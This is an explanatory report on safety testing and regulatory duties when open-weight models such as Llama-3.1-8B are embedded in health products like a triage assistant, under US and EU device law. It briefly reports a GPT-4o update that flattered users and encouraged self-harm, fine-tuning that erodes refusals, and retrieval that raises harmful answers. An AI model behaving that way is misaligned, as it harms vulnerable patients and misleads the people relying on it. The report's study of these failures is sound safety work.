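# Who Owes Safety Evaluation When Open-Weight Models Are Embedded in Health Products

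## The companies in the chain and the tests each could run

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A company can run such a model on its own computers, train it further on medical text and build a health product around it, such as a symptom checker or a tool that sorts patients by urgency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. Patients always use the model as part of such a system, and three or four organisations have usually shaped the answers they get. Each organisation could have tested its part first, but can find some reason to think that another should have done the testing.

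### Four parties and one example

A hypothetical chain starts with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Meta, the *model developer*, published on 23 July 2024. It is small enough to run on one good graphics card, and its download page recently showed about 1.6 million downloads in a month. A second company, the *fine-tuner*, trains the model further on medical text and passes on the result. A third, the *product manufacturer*, turns that into a triage assistant, which advises patients how soon they need care. The manufacturer writes the standing instructions that steer the model (the prompt) and adds a search over triage guidelines that gives the model relevant passages along with the patient's question (retrieval). It also adds filters, a crisis-help message and a chat window, and sells the product under its own name. A hospital, the *deploying organisation*, buys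 the assistant and puts it on its website. The model and its licence are real, but the other three parties are invented.

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the chain in the same four places, but the names vary widely between documents.

| Party | In the example | Usual term in the EU AI Act | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Meta | provider of a general-purpose AI model | foundation model developer |
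| Fine-tuner | the second company | sometimes a model provider in its own right | downstream model provider |
| Product manufacturer | the third company | provider of an AI system | sponsor, integrator, application developer |
| Deploying organisation | the hospital | deployer | user, customer |

People often call a company that builds an app on someone else's model a "deployer", but under the EU AI Act that company is usually a provider, and the deployer is the hospital. "Developer" is also ambiguous. In the model card for *Llama 3.1 8B*, the public description that accompanies the model, Meta writes that "developers" should do safety testing before they deploy an application, by which it means the companies downstream, not itself. A contract that assigns a test to "the developer" or "the provider" may therefore leave it unclear who must run it. It is safer to identify the company by what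 it does, whether that is training the weights, changing them or selling the product.

One organisation can also hold several roles. More than 300 Chinese hospitals had installed the open-weight model DeepSeek on their own premises by 9 March 2025, according to *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology* (Chang, Xu and Wei, 2025), a letter by three neurosurgeons in Beijing. Hospitals connected it to their information systems for discharge summaries, decision support and health education. The letter says local installation appeals to hospitals because patient data stays in the building, running costs are low, and they can train the model on their own cases. A hospital that does all of this is fine-tuner, builder and deploying organisation at once, and has no seller to ask about testing. The letter praises the technology but does not describe how those hospitals tested it.

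A closer counterpart to the triage assistant comes from Hong Kong. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) describes a triage aid that two emergency doctors built and evaluated themselves. It retrieves both guidelines and past cases. Builders who work in an emergency department know which mistakes matter there, but their evaluation of their own tool is not independent.

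### How open weights differ from a rented model

Instead of downloading a model, a company can rent a hosted one, which runs on the developer's servers and receives questions through an interface. This arrangement changes what each party can test and what it can do after finding a fault.

A downloaded model does not change unless somebody replaces it, so the version that the manufacturer tested in March will otherwise still be answering patients in November. A manufacturer that rents access to another company's model cannot count on this. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the FDA asked how manufacturers should detect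 and evaluate changes to a third party's model. Such changes can matter a great deal. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hall Render, notes that the outside model may influence what the product refuses to answer and how it formats its output. A triage assistant that runs on a downloaded copy mostly avoids this problem, but the problem returns if the manufacturer runs the open-weight model on a hosting company's servers and lets that company choose the version. The drawback of an unchanging model is that its knowledge becomes outdated. The training data for Llama-3.1-8B ends in December 2023, so the product will reflect a guideline that changed in 2025 only if the fine-tuner or the manufacturer adds it.

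Open weights are also easier to examine, because anyone can run any test on them, as often as they like, without the developer's permission. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), which measured how models respond to harmful questions, left out commercial models because the questions would have broken the terms of service. But most open-weight releases omit the training data, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops such models. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's advisers, acknowledges that a manufacturer may find it hard to learn how someone else trained a model, or to detect the biases it inherits. For example, the builder of the triage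 assistant can test Llama extensively and still not know which medical texts it was trained on.

A developer that releases a model's weights gives up control over the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI fixed this by restoring the earlier version for everyone. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which it published as open weights a few months later. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) acknowledges that the company can neither add protections nor revoke access after release. It also warns that some builders will have to recreate the safeguards that surround OpenAI's hosted models. A manufacturer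 that switches from a hosted model to a downloaded one may therefore lose filtering it did not know it had.

The model developer also cannot see how people use its model, and a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Suppose Meta discovered that Llama-3.1-8B misreads drug doses. Meta asks people who download the model from its page for contact details, so it could perhaps write to the fine-tuner. But it would have no list of the manufacturers that got the model from the fine-tuner, or of the hospitals that bought those manufacturers' products.

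No negotiated contract fills this gap either, because the fine-tuner accepted Meta's standard licence. Under that licence, the model comes "as is", the user alone decides whether it suits the purpose, and the user must cover Meta against claims by third parties. Meta can end the licence if the user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. No clause obliges Meta to warn users of a fault, answer a manufacturer's questions or help with a test. The licence does require a fine-tuned version that a company passes on to have a name beginning with "Llama", and a product that contains it to display "Built with Llama", so the hospital can at least find out what its triage assistant runs on.

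### Four levels of test

Companies in this chain can test the published model, the fine-tuned model, the finished product, or the product as it runs at a particular site. A system that passes at one stage may still fail at the next, because it has changed in between.

Testing the published model can reveal that it performs worse in some languages. Meta lists Spanish, Hindi and Thai among the languages that Llama 3.1 supports. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, Meta's own scores for the 8-billion-parameter version are 62 in Spanish, 51 in Hindi and 50 in Thai. A later test of the triage assistant in Thai might also find poor answers, but the tester would not know whether they came from the original weights, the medical fine-tuning or a bad translation of the guidelines. Only a test of the published model can show that the weakness was there from the start and is therefore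 in every other product built on the same weights. A developer that runs this test before publication can also still hold the model back.

Fine-tuning creates a new model with new faults. Even ordinary, well-meant training data can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, as both Casper and colleagues and Tse and colleagues note. In the example, the medical version of Llama might explain how to misuse a prescription drug where the original would have declined. Meta could not have caught this, because the medical version did not exist when Meta ran its tests. The manufacturer might also miss it, because its filter may block the bad answers during testing but later fail to recognise a patient's wording of the request. To find the fault reliably, someone has to ask the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning, without the filter.

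A *finished-product test* examines the product as patients or clinicians will use it, including its prompts, retrieval, filters and interface. Testing the parts separately is not enough, as research on retrieval shows. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared eleven language models with and without retrieval and found that even a safe model with safe documents can produce unsafe answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser then tried to separate the causes, using five models. With no documents, one of these models, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, gave correct (and so potentially dangerous) answers to 6.4% of 346 harmful questions. That rose to 41.3% when one of the supplied Wikipedia articles contained the answer, but fell to 4.3% with articles on the same topic that lacked the answer and 0.3% with random articles. For this model, the risk came mainly from documents that contained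 the answer, not from retrieval itself. The questions excluded medical advice, so the figures do not predict how a triage assistant would behave, but they do show that a model's refusals when tested alone are weak evidence about its refusals inside a product.

ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, is a cleaner example. It is a hosted product, but it has the same kinds of parts. It can display a banner that directs people in crisis to a helpline. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool with two descriptions of a patient with suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only the patient's symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results, although the danger to the patient was the same. Because the banner belongs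 to the product, a test of the underlying model could not have revealed this failure.

The better-known result of that study is less secure. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the tool sent 52% of emergencies to a less urgent level of care. That is 33 of 64 responses, all to variants of four written cases, and each response had to be one of four letters. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same four cases, without the variants. The rate was 17% with the original exam-style wording, 50% when the models answered in free text, and 21% when they read a patient-style message but still had to pick a letter. The paper did not test ChatGPT Health, so the original finding may well hold for that product. But when the rate varies this much with the format, it is hard to use unless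 the test resembles what patients will do.

The last level is the local site. Tse and colleagues make the general point that a change of setting can alter a model's risks even when its capabilities stay the same. For example, the triage assistant might correctly recognise a possible heart attack and alert the duty nurse, but the hospital might send those alerts to an inbox that nobody reads after six in the evening. The manufacturer could not have found that fault, because the hospital set up the inbox. The weak Thai scores, a minor concern for most buyers, are also a serious problem for a hospital with many Thai-speaking patients.

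### Owing a test, being able to run it, and paying for its absence

"Who is responsible for testing?" combines three questions: who is legally required to test, who is best placed to do it, and who pays if nobody tested and a patient was harmed. The second depends on who has the materials, the skill and the chance to act on the result.

The company best placed to run a test is often not the one responsible for it or the one that pays. When a refusal disappears in fine-tuning, the fine-tuner is best placed to test for the loss, since it has both versions of the model and can easily compare them. Yet Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA's discussion paper, which is not binding guidance, makes the manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished device. In older guidance on off-the-shelf software,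 quoted in its 2024 briefing, the FDA wrote that the manufacturer "gives up software life cycle control, but still bears the responsibility". Another company might bear the financial cost, since Meta's licence makes the licensee pay for certain claims against Meta, but that clause does not cause anyone to run a test.

Advice differs from all three. Meta says downstream companies should test their applications, and they are probably best placed to test a finished triage assistant. But this advice does not by itself create a legal duty for them or settle whether Meta has duties of its own.

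## Deciding whether the product is a medical device

Medical device law imposes the strongest duties to test a health product, so a manufacturer first has to find out whether that law applies. In both the US and the EU, this depends mainly on the product's *intended use*, which is what the manufacturer means it to do, judged from its claims, its design and the circumstances of its sale. The choice of model hardly matters. Suppose three manufacturers download the same copy of Llama-3.1-8B. One sells a wellness chatbot that coaches people on sleep and stress, another sells a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the doctor's notes, and the third sells the triage assistant. These products will not all have the same legal status, and one new feature or line of advertising can change a product's status.

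### The US definition and its two main exceptions

Under US law, a device is an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. Software can be a device too, but in December 2016 Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition. The two relevant exceptions are decision support for health professionals and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle.

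The FDA reissued its guidance on both in January 2026. Critics had argued that its 2022 guidance on decision support imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026). The FDA did not ask for public comment on the new versions. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size.

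The current text on decision support, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January. Software escapes the device definition only if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test or a pattern of repeated measurements.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or published guidelines.
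- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The condition on images and signals rules out features that are easy to add to a chatbot. A single blood pressure reading is medical information, but glucose readings every 30 minutes form a pattern. An ordinary photo becomes a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. If a manufacturer switches to a model that can read pictures and then invites users to send photos of rashes, it has probably made a device.

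The condition on medical information is hard to apply to language models. In one FDA example, software remains a device because its diagnostic recommendation uses information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. Searching published guidelines helps, but the model's answer also depends on its training data, which open-weight developers rarely disclose. The FDA does not settle whether relying on undisclosed training data is enough on its own to make a product a device.

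Recommendations must also go to professionals, because the FDA treats software that advises patients or caregivers as a device. Software for professionals should offer options instead of a directive. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the software may present just that one, and the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements. A product that does this is still legally a device, and its manufacturer relies on a policy statement that does not bind the agency, which is weaker protection than a statutory exclusion.

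The independent-review condition comes closest to a duty to test. The FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the data behind the software and the results of the studies that validated it, including any patient groups for whom it is untested or unreliable. In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but the FDA still counts it as a device, partly because doctors cannot tell whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate. A manufacturer that wants to use this exception therefore needs validation results to show its customers, even though no regulator will review them before launch. Software for urgent decisions cannot qualify because the professional would have no time to check it.

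The triage assistant does not qualify as non-device software because it advises patients. Giving it to nurses instead would probably not change that, because many of its decisions are urgent. The FDA's list of devices includes software that indicates whether to transfer a suspected stroke patient to a larger centre. By contrast, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that helps professionals direct patients with chronic low back pain to conservative care or a surgeon.

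Even when a product is a device, the FDA does not always enforce the device requirements. For patient-facing software, the agency still applies its older policy on mobile medical applications, which lists functions for which it does not intend to enforce them. These include symptom questionnaires that recommend a type of health facility. A simple triage questionnaire could fit that description, but a language model probably does not, because its answers can go far beyond a fixed set of recommendations. A manufacturer that hopes to rely on this policy should ask the FDA first.

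Such manufacturers also have less official advice on how to test. The FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). But the decision-support guidance issued three weeks later still lists that document among existing policies and links to the version published by an international group of regulators.

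The other exception covers the wellness chatbot. By statute, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) adds a policy of not regulating low-risk wellness products, even if some are technically devices. Manufacturers may claim that a product helps people relax or sleep, or that tracking sleep and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help people live well with anxiety. They may not claim that a product helps treat an anxiety disorder.

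The test for "low risk" suits physical products better than chatbots. A product fails if it pierces the skin, is implanted, or uses a technology that may endanger people without regulatory controls, such as a laser. Bad advice could fail a product only under the last criterion, and none of the FDA's examples of risky products involves bad advice. The FDA also warns that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective. A sleep coach built on Llama can therefore reach the public without safety testing under device law.

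### The EU definition and Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the manufacturer's intention, but it has no exception for software that advises professionals. It covers software intended for the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease. The manufacturer's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation are the evidence of that intention.

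Manufacturers usually apply the definition using the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019). The group represents national governments, and its guidance does not bind courts. The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) reports that the group issued a revision in June 2025. The main steps in the May 2025 draft of that revision are to ask whether the software does more than store, send or simply look up data, whether it does so for the benefit of individual patients, and whether it has a medical purpose. If all three answers are yes, the software is a device, whether a doctor or a patient reads the output. According to the group, the risk of harm does not affect this decision.

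Risk matters at the next step, when the manufacturer classifies the device. *Rule 11* of the regulation places software in class IIa if it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they may cause death or irreversible harm. Software that neither informs such decisions nor monitors the body falls into class I. Manufacturers can certify many class I devices themselves, but from class IIa upwards they need a *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised to assess devices. That requirement also makes an AI device high-risk under the EU AI Act, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains.

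The triage assistant's class is uncertain. If it tells someone having a heart attack to wait until Monday, that person may die, so a literal reading of Rule 11 points to class III. But the Medical Device Coordination Group also offers a table that classifies software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the influence of the software. For critical conditions, software that diagnoses or treats is in class III, software that "drives" clinical management is in IIb, and software that only informs it is in IIa. The international framework behind the table classes triage as driving management, which suggests IIb. A notified body could still object that a patient alone at home has no doctor to correct the advice. In either class, the manufacturer cannot simply certify its own tests.

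Rule 11 may change, because the European Commission proposed new wording in December 2025. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reported that a Commission official said the aim was to keep software with limited impact on patients out of the higher classes. The industry body COCIR objects in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that terms such as "inform" and "drive" remain too vague. The triage assistant's class depends on these terms. Governments were still examining the proposal in June 2026, and the European Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). For now, manufacturers should plan for the existing rule.

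### Three products on the same model

No regulator has ruled on the three invented products, but the guidance supports these likely answers.

| Product | US | EU | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellness chatbot for sleep and stress | Not a device, or one the FDA leaves alone | Not a device | A claim to treat anxiety or depression |
| Note-writing tool | Probably not a device | Transcription is not a device; summaries are less certain | Suggested diagnoses or treatments |
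| Triage assistant for patients | Device, though the FDA may not enforce the rules for simple questionnaires | Device, probably class IIb or III | Offering only general information, with no advice on the user's own case |

The wellness chatbot's manufacturer cannot safely use the same advertising everywhere. The FDA accepts the claim about living well with anxiety, but in the EU alleviating disease is a medical purpose. The Medical Device Coordination Group treats fitness apps as non-medical, but the devices listed in its draft include an app that tracks users' moods and selects exercises and videos to reduce symptoms of depression. A chatbot could do much the same through conversation.

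In the EU, the note-writing tool's summaries are difficult to classify. The group regards speech-to-text as ordinary communication software, but software that creates or modifies medical information may be a device if it does so for a medical purpose. Unlike a transcription tool, a model that reduces a twenty-minute consultation to six lines has to choose what to leave out. Warnings about drug interactions would make the tool a device, since the group counts them as a medical function. In the US, the same warnings could remain outside the device definition if they met the four conditions for decision support. The FDA lists patient summaries among the functions that can also qualify for this exclusion.

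Regulators on both sides can treat one part of a product as a device and another part as ordinary software. The manufacturer of the note-writing tool could add a diagnostic feature without turning the tool's billing function into a device, but it would have to examine how the parts affect one another. For example, if the diagnostic feature relies on the model's summary, a symptom missing from the summary becomes a fault in the device.

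Device status is therefore a poor guide to how much testing a product needs. A note that omits a penicillin allergy can kill a patient even if the tool that wrote it is not a device in either jurisdiction.

### When the model goes beyond the intended use

A language model can answer many questions that its manufacturer never meant it to answer. In *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-like Output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) gave GPT-4, a hosted model, and Llama-3, an open-weight one, written cases in which a clinician enters details about a patient and asks for more advice as the case develops. The prompts included one or several examples of answers that would keep a product outside the device definition under the FDA's guidance. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they ran every combination of inputs five times and measured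 how often the output met their criteria for device-like support.

Weissman told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that both models gave device-like advice in many clinical settings despite the examples. This happened most often in emergencies. For a likely cardiac arrest, both recommended calling emergency services and giving aspirin, which a bystander could do. Both also recommended oxygen, and Llama-3 suggested an intravenous line, which requires a trained clinician.

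The cases were simulated, and much newer models now exist. The researchers also tested models steered by prompts, so a finished product with good filters might do better. Under the FDA's 2026 guidance, some answers that offered a single recommendation would no longer attract enforcement. But the main finding probably still holds, because urgent advice remains outside the exception for decision support, and the models strayed outside it most when giving such advice.

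Whether a product is legally a medical device depends on its intended use, so device-like output alone does not make it one. But the study gives the wellness chatbot's manufacturer good reason to doubt that a disclaimer, or an instruction to avoid medical advice, will keep the chatbot to the uses the manufacturer claims for it. The manufacturer should ask the finished product about chest pain, overdoses and new symptoms, repeating each question several times, and count how often it diagnoses or recommends treatment. If the chatbot often does either and the manufacturer sells it unchanged, the manufacturer will find it harder to argue that it never intended this use.

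OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and describes it as "support, not diagnosis", according to Medical Economics, although users can connect their health records and ask about their own laboratory results. Martin and Peile (2026), writing for Harvard Law School's Petrie-Flom Center, argue that it is an unregulated device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral to care. OpenAI's response to the triage study by Ramaswamy and colleagues may support their argument. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* reports the company's objection that the tool normally asks follow-up questions to gather context in medical situations. That is a fair criticism of the test, but it also means the product collects information about a patient before giving advice. The argument is plausible in the US, where a product's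 design can be evidence of its intended use, but harder to make in the EU, where the definition refers to the manufacturer's own statements.

### What a product outside device law still owes

Consumer-protection law applies whether or not a product is a medical device. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) expects companies to have competent and reliable scientific evidence before they make a health claim. In 2015 it acted against the marketers of MelApp and Mole Detective, two apps that claimed to assess melanoma risk from photos of moles. The settlements barred the companies from repeating such claims without human clinical testing. In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lets authorities demand evidence for a trader's factual claims.

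This duty depends on what a company chooses to advertise. A chatbot advertised as "clinically proven to reduce stress" needs a good study, but one advertised only as pleasant conversation at bedtime needs very little evidence. The evidence also only has to support the claim, and a trial that finds users feel calmer would not show how the chatbot responds to someone who mentions an overdose.

Claims about accuracy can also create a need for evidence. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI product, similar to the note-writing tool, that summarised patients' records. It advertised a severe error rate below one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that such figures were probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed in a September 2024 settlement to disclose how it defines and calculates these figures.

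State laws on health chatbots mostly restrict what companies may offer or say. The table covers several of them as enacted.

| State law | Main effect | Does it require safety testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois law on AI therapy (August 2025) | Bans AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions; licensed therapists may use it for support tasks | No |
| California AB 489 (in force January 2026) | Bans AI products from implying that they hold a health care licence | No |
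| California AB 3030 (in force January 2025) | Makes health facilities label clinical messages to patients that AI wrote and no licensed professional reviewed | No |
| California SB 243 (in force January 2026) | Makes operators of companion chatbots disclose that users are talking to AI and maintain a protocol for suicidal users | No general test before launch |
| Utah HB 452 (in force May 2025) | Makes mental health chatbots disclose that they are AI and restricts the use of personal data | No, but testing can support a legal defence |

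An AI therapist would be illegal in Illinois even if it tested well. The state's law allows self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so the sleep coach may be acceptable if its manufacturer does not present it as a therapist. California's SB 243 is closer to a safety requirement because operators must have a working procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A careful company would test that procedure with users' distress phrased in unexpected ways, since having a written procedure does not prove it will work in those cases.

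Utah's law offers the clearest incentive to test. A supplier can defend itself against certain claims if it has followed a written policy that includes testing the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards. The policy must aim to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. A supplier that skips the testing loses this defence, but skipping it is not in itself illegal.

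These laws are new and may change. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although the order does not itself repeal those laws. A manufacturer should check each state's current law before launch, and again when it adds a feature or changes its advertising.

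## Whom US device law holds responsible

In the US, the company that puts a device on the market must show that the whole device is safe and effective, including any parts from other suppliers. For the triage assistant, that company is the product manufacturer. Neither Meta nor the fine-tuner has to send the FDA any test results as long as it supplies only a component.

### Why the duty falls on the manufacturer

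FDA regulations define a manufacturer as anyone who designs, makes, assembles or processes a finished device. The statute also counts components as devices, so the FDA has some power over the companies that make them. But the agency's quality rule exempts companies that make only components and encourages them to follow it. In 1993 the FDA proposed to end that exemption, but it dropped the proposal before issuing the final rule in 1996 and left manufacturers to control the components they buy. The rule lists software among possible components, so a model developer can be in the same position as a company that makes batteries for heart monitors.

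Manufacturers of many devices must make a submission to the FDA before launch. The usual route, 510(k), requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. The submitter of a 510(k) must state that, to the best of its knowledge, the information is truthful and leaves out no material fact. The triage assistant's manufacturer would therefore have to make this statement about evidence on a model it did not train.

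Few generative products have gone through this process. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, disagrees. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model for conversation, built on a fixed protocol. The triage assistant's manufacturer could copy that design by using Llama to collect symptoms and fixed rules to set the level of urgency. It would then have less to prove about the model, but would still have to show that Llama collects the symptoms correctly.

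The manufacturer must also run a quality system, and for software this usually applies even if the device needs no FDA submission. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rule has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. Its design controls require the manufacturer to document what the product must do, verify that the design meets those requirements, and validate that a representative version of the product works for its intended use. The manufacturer cannot use Llama's score on a medical exam as this validation, because patients will not use Llama on its own.

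Supplier controls are harder to apply to a free download. The standard requires manufacturers to evaluate suppliers in proportion to the risk, check what they deliver and, where applicable, get a written agreement that they will announce changes in advance. The triage assistant's manufacturer can do this with the fine-tuner by asking for training records and test results and writing a duty to announce changes into the contract. It has no such leverage over Meta, whose standard licence doesn't oblige it to provide records or test results or to announce changes.

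A manufacturer must validate its finished design, so it would gain little by arguing that free weights fall outside supplier controls. It might argue this because the standard refers to purchased product, whereas the FDA's old rule covered anything "purchased or otherwise received". When nobody can question the supplier, it makes sense to test the delivered files more thoroughly. FDA inspectors can also now ask for a manufacturer's supplier audit reports, which they could not get in routine inspections under the old rule.

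### Downloaded weights as off-the-shelf software

The FDA's guidance *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices*, first written in the 1990s and last revised in August 2023, advises manufacturers on using generally available software whose life cycle they do not fully control. Downloaded model weights fit that definition well. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it should expect questions from the FDA's reviewers.

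| What the guidance asks for | What that could mean for the triage assistant |
|---|---|
| The software's identity and version, and why it suits the device | The exact Llama release, a digital fingerprint of the files, and a reason for choosing a small general model |
| Its technical needs and limitations | The hardware, the numerical precision, the supported languages and the end of the training data in December 2023 |
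| Evidence that it works | Tests of the model inside the product, and a list of known faults |
| A way to keep control of it | Safeguards against loading the wrong copy, and a plan for replacing the model |
| A hazard analysis | Each possible harm, its severity and its possible causes |

The fingerprint matters because other people republish compressed copies of popular models under similar names, and these copies can give different answers from the originals. A manufacturer that writes only "Llama 3.1" in its file has not identified what it tested.

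For the hazard analysis, the manufacturer can start from a harm and work back to its causes. Suppose a patient with a heart attack is advised to wait. The model may have misjudged the symptoms, or the search may have found no guideline, so the model answered without one. In a long conversation, the software may have cut off the early message that mentioned chest pain. Only the first fault lies in the weights, so a better model would not fix the others. The manufacturer needs a safeguard for each cause, such as a fixed rule that gives emergency advice whenever a patient mentions chest pain, and needs to test that each safeguard works.

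The FDA asks more of a manufacturer when a software flaw could probably cause death or serious injury before any safeguards are considered. A triage assistant would almost certainly meet that condition. Its manufacturer should show that the software's developer used sound methods, and the FDA recommends auditing the developer. The FDA warns that the software may not be appropriate for the device if an audit is impossible and the risk remains high even with safeguards.

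The need to audit the developer is probably the biggest obstacle to using open weights in a high-risk device, because Meta's licence gives the manufacturer no right to audit Meta. The manufacturer can reduce the remaining risk with fixed rules and a narrower purpose, or argue that its own extensive tests make up for the missing audit. The guidance does not specify how much testing would be enough. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also explain how it would maintain the software if the developer stopped supporting it. Open weights help here because the manufacturer keeps its copy of Llama and can train it further, while a company that rents a model may lose it when the vendor retires it.

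Testing cannot fully make up for Meta's undisclosed training data. The manufacturer does not know how well the data represents different groups of patients, or whether it includes the manufacturer's own test cases. Such overlap, called contamination, can make a weak model look good because it may have already seen the answers. Innolitics' *Foundation Models (LLM, LAM, LVM, LxM) and FDA Clearance* advises manufacturers to include data in their test set that the model was not trained on. For Llama 3.1, unpublished cases written after December 2023 would not be in Meta's training data. The fine-tuner may have used newer material, so the manufacturer also has to ask the fine-tuner what it used. The manufacturer can detect biases and outdated advice only through the model's answers, and finding a wrong answer about one drug does not show that the answers about other drugs are right.

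### The discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for views on whether generative AI needs a different approach. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (docket FDA-2026-N-7874), contains 26 questions and is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA states that the paper does not set expectations for future submissions, and it leaves open whether the paper's ideas would need new legal powers.

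The paper would not change who holds the main duty. The FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", as quoted by Innolitics. The agency would evaluate the final product as configured for real use, "and not the foundation model standing alone" (a general-purpose model that others adapt, such as Llama). The evidence would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in real or realistic care. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA also asks whether independent third parties could do some of this testing, and how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies should share the monitoring after launch. The agency seems less settled about who should monitor a product in use than about who must prove beforehand that it works.

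Under the paper's approach, the amount of evidence required would depend on how independently the product acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. In the FDA's examples, as Innolitics describes them, advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though the product only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rank. The triage assistant's manufacturer would probably need strong evidence if the FDA adopted this approach.

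### A confidential file from the model developer

The manufacturer is responsible for the model in its product, even though the model's developer knows more about it. To narrow that gap, the FDA suggests a voluntary *Foundation Model Device Master File*, which would use an existing programme for confidential information from suppliers. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc, a lawyer at the firm, compares it with a practice for medicines. A maker of gel capsules may want to keep its recipe from the drug companies that buy them, but the FDA needs the recipe to assess the drug.

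Hall Render lists the contents the FDA has in mind. The table compares them with the model card Meta already publishes for Llama 3.1.

| Proposed content | In Meta's public model card | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model architecture | Yes, and anyone can inspect the weights | Little |
| Origin of the training data | About 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) from publicly available sources | The sources, including the medical ones |
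| Supported uses, known limitations and failure modes | General uses and a general warning about inaccurate answers | Medical uses and medical failures |
| Health benchmarks and results for subgroups | General exams, with no separate health results | Both, though others can run such tests |
| Safety guardrails | Advice to add separate filters | Their performance on medical questions |
| Commitments about updates | A statement that improved versions will follow | A promise to tell users about faults |
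| Availability of audit logs | No | Little, since the manufacturer can keep its own logs |

The developer or platform provider that files the information would decide who may use it. Under the FDA's instructions for the existing programme, the file's holder writes a letter of authorisation to its client, and the client includes the letter in its submission. The FDA can then read the file without the client seeing it. This protects trade secrets, but the reviewer might know about a weakness that the manufacturer has never tested for.

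A master file would not clear the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that each manufacturer would still have to demonstrate the safety and effectiveness of its own device. This is because the FDA focuses on a product's intended use. The file would mainly save work when many manufacturers build on one model.

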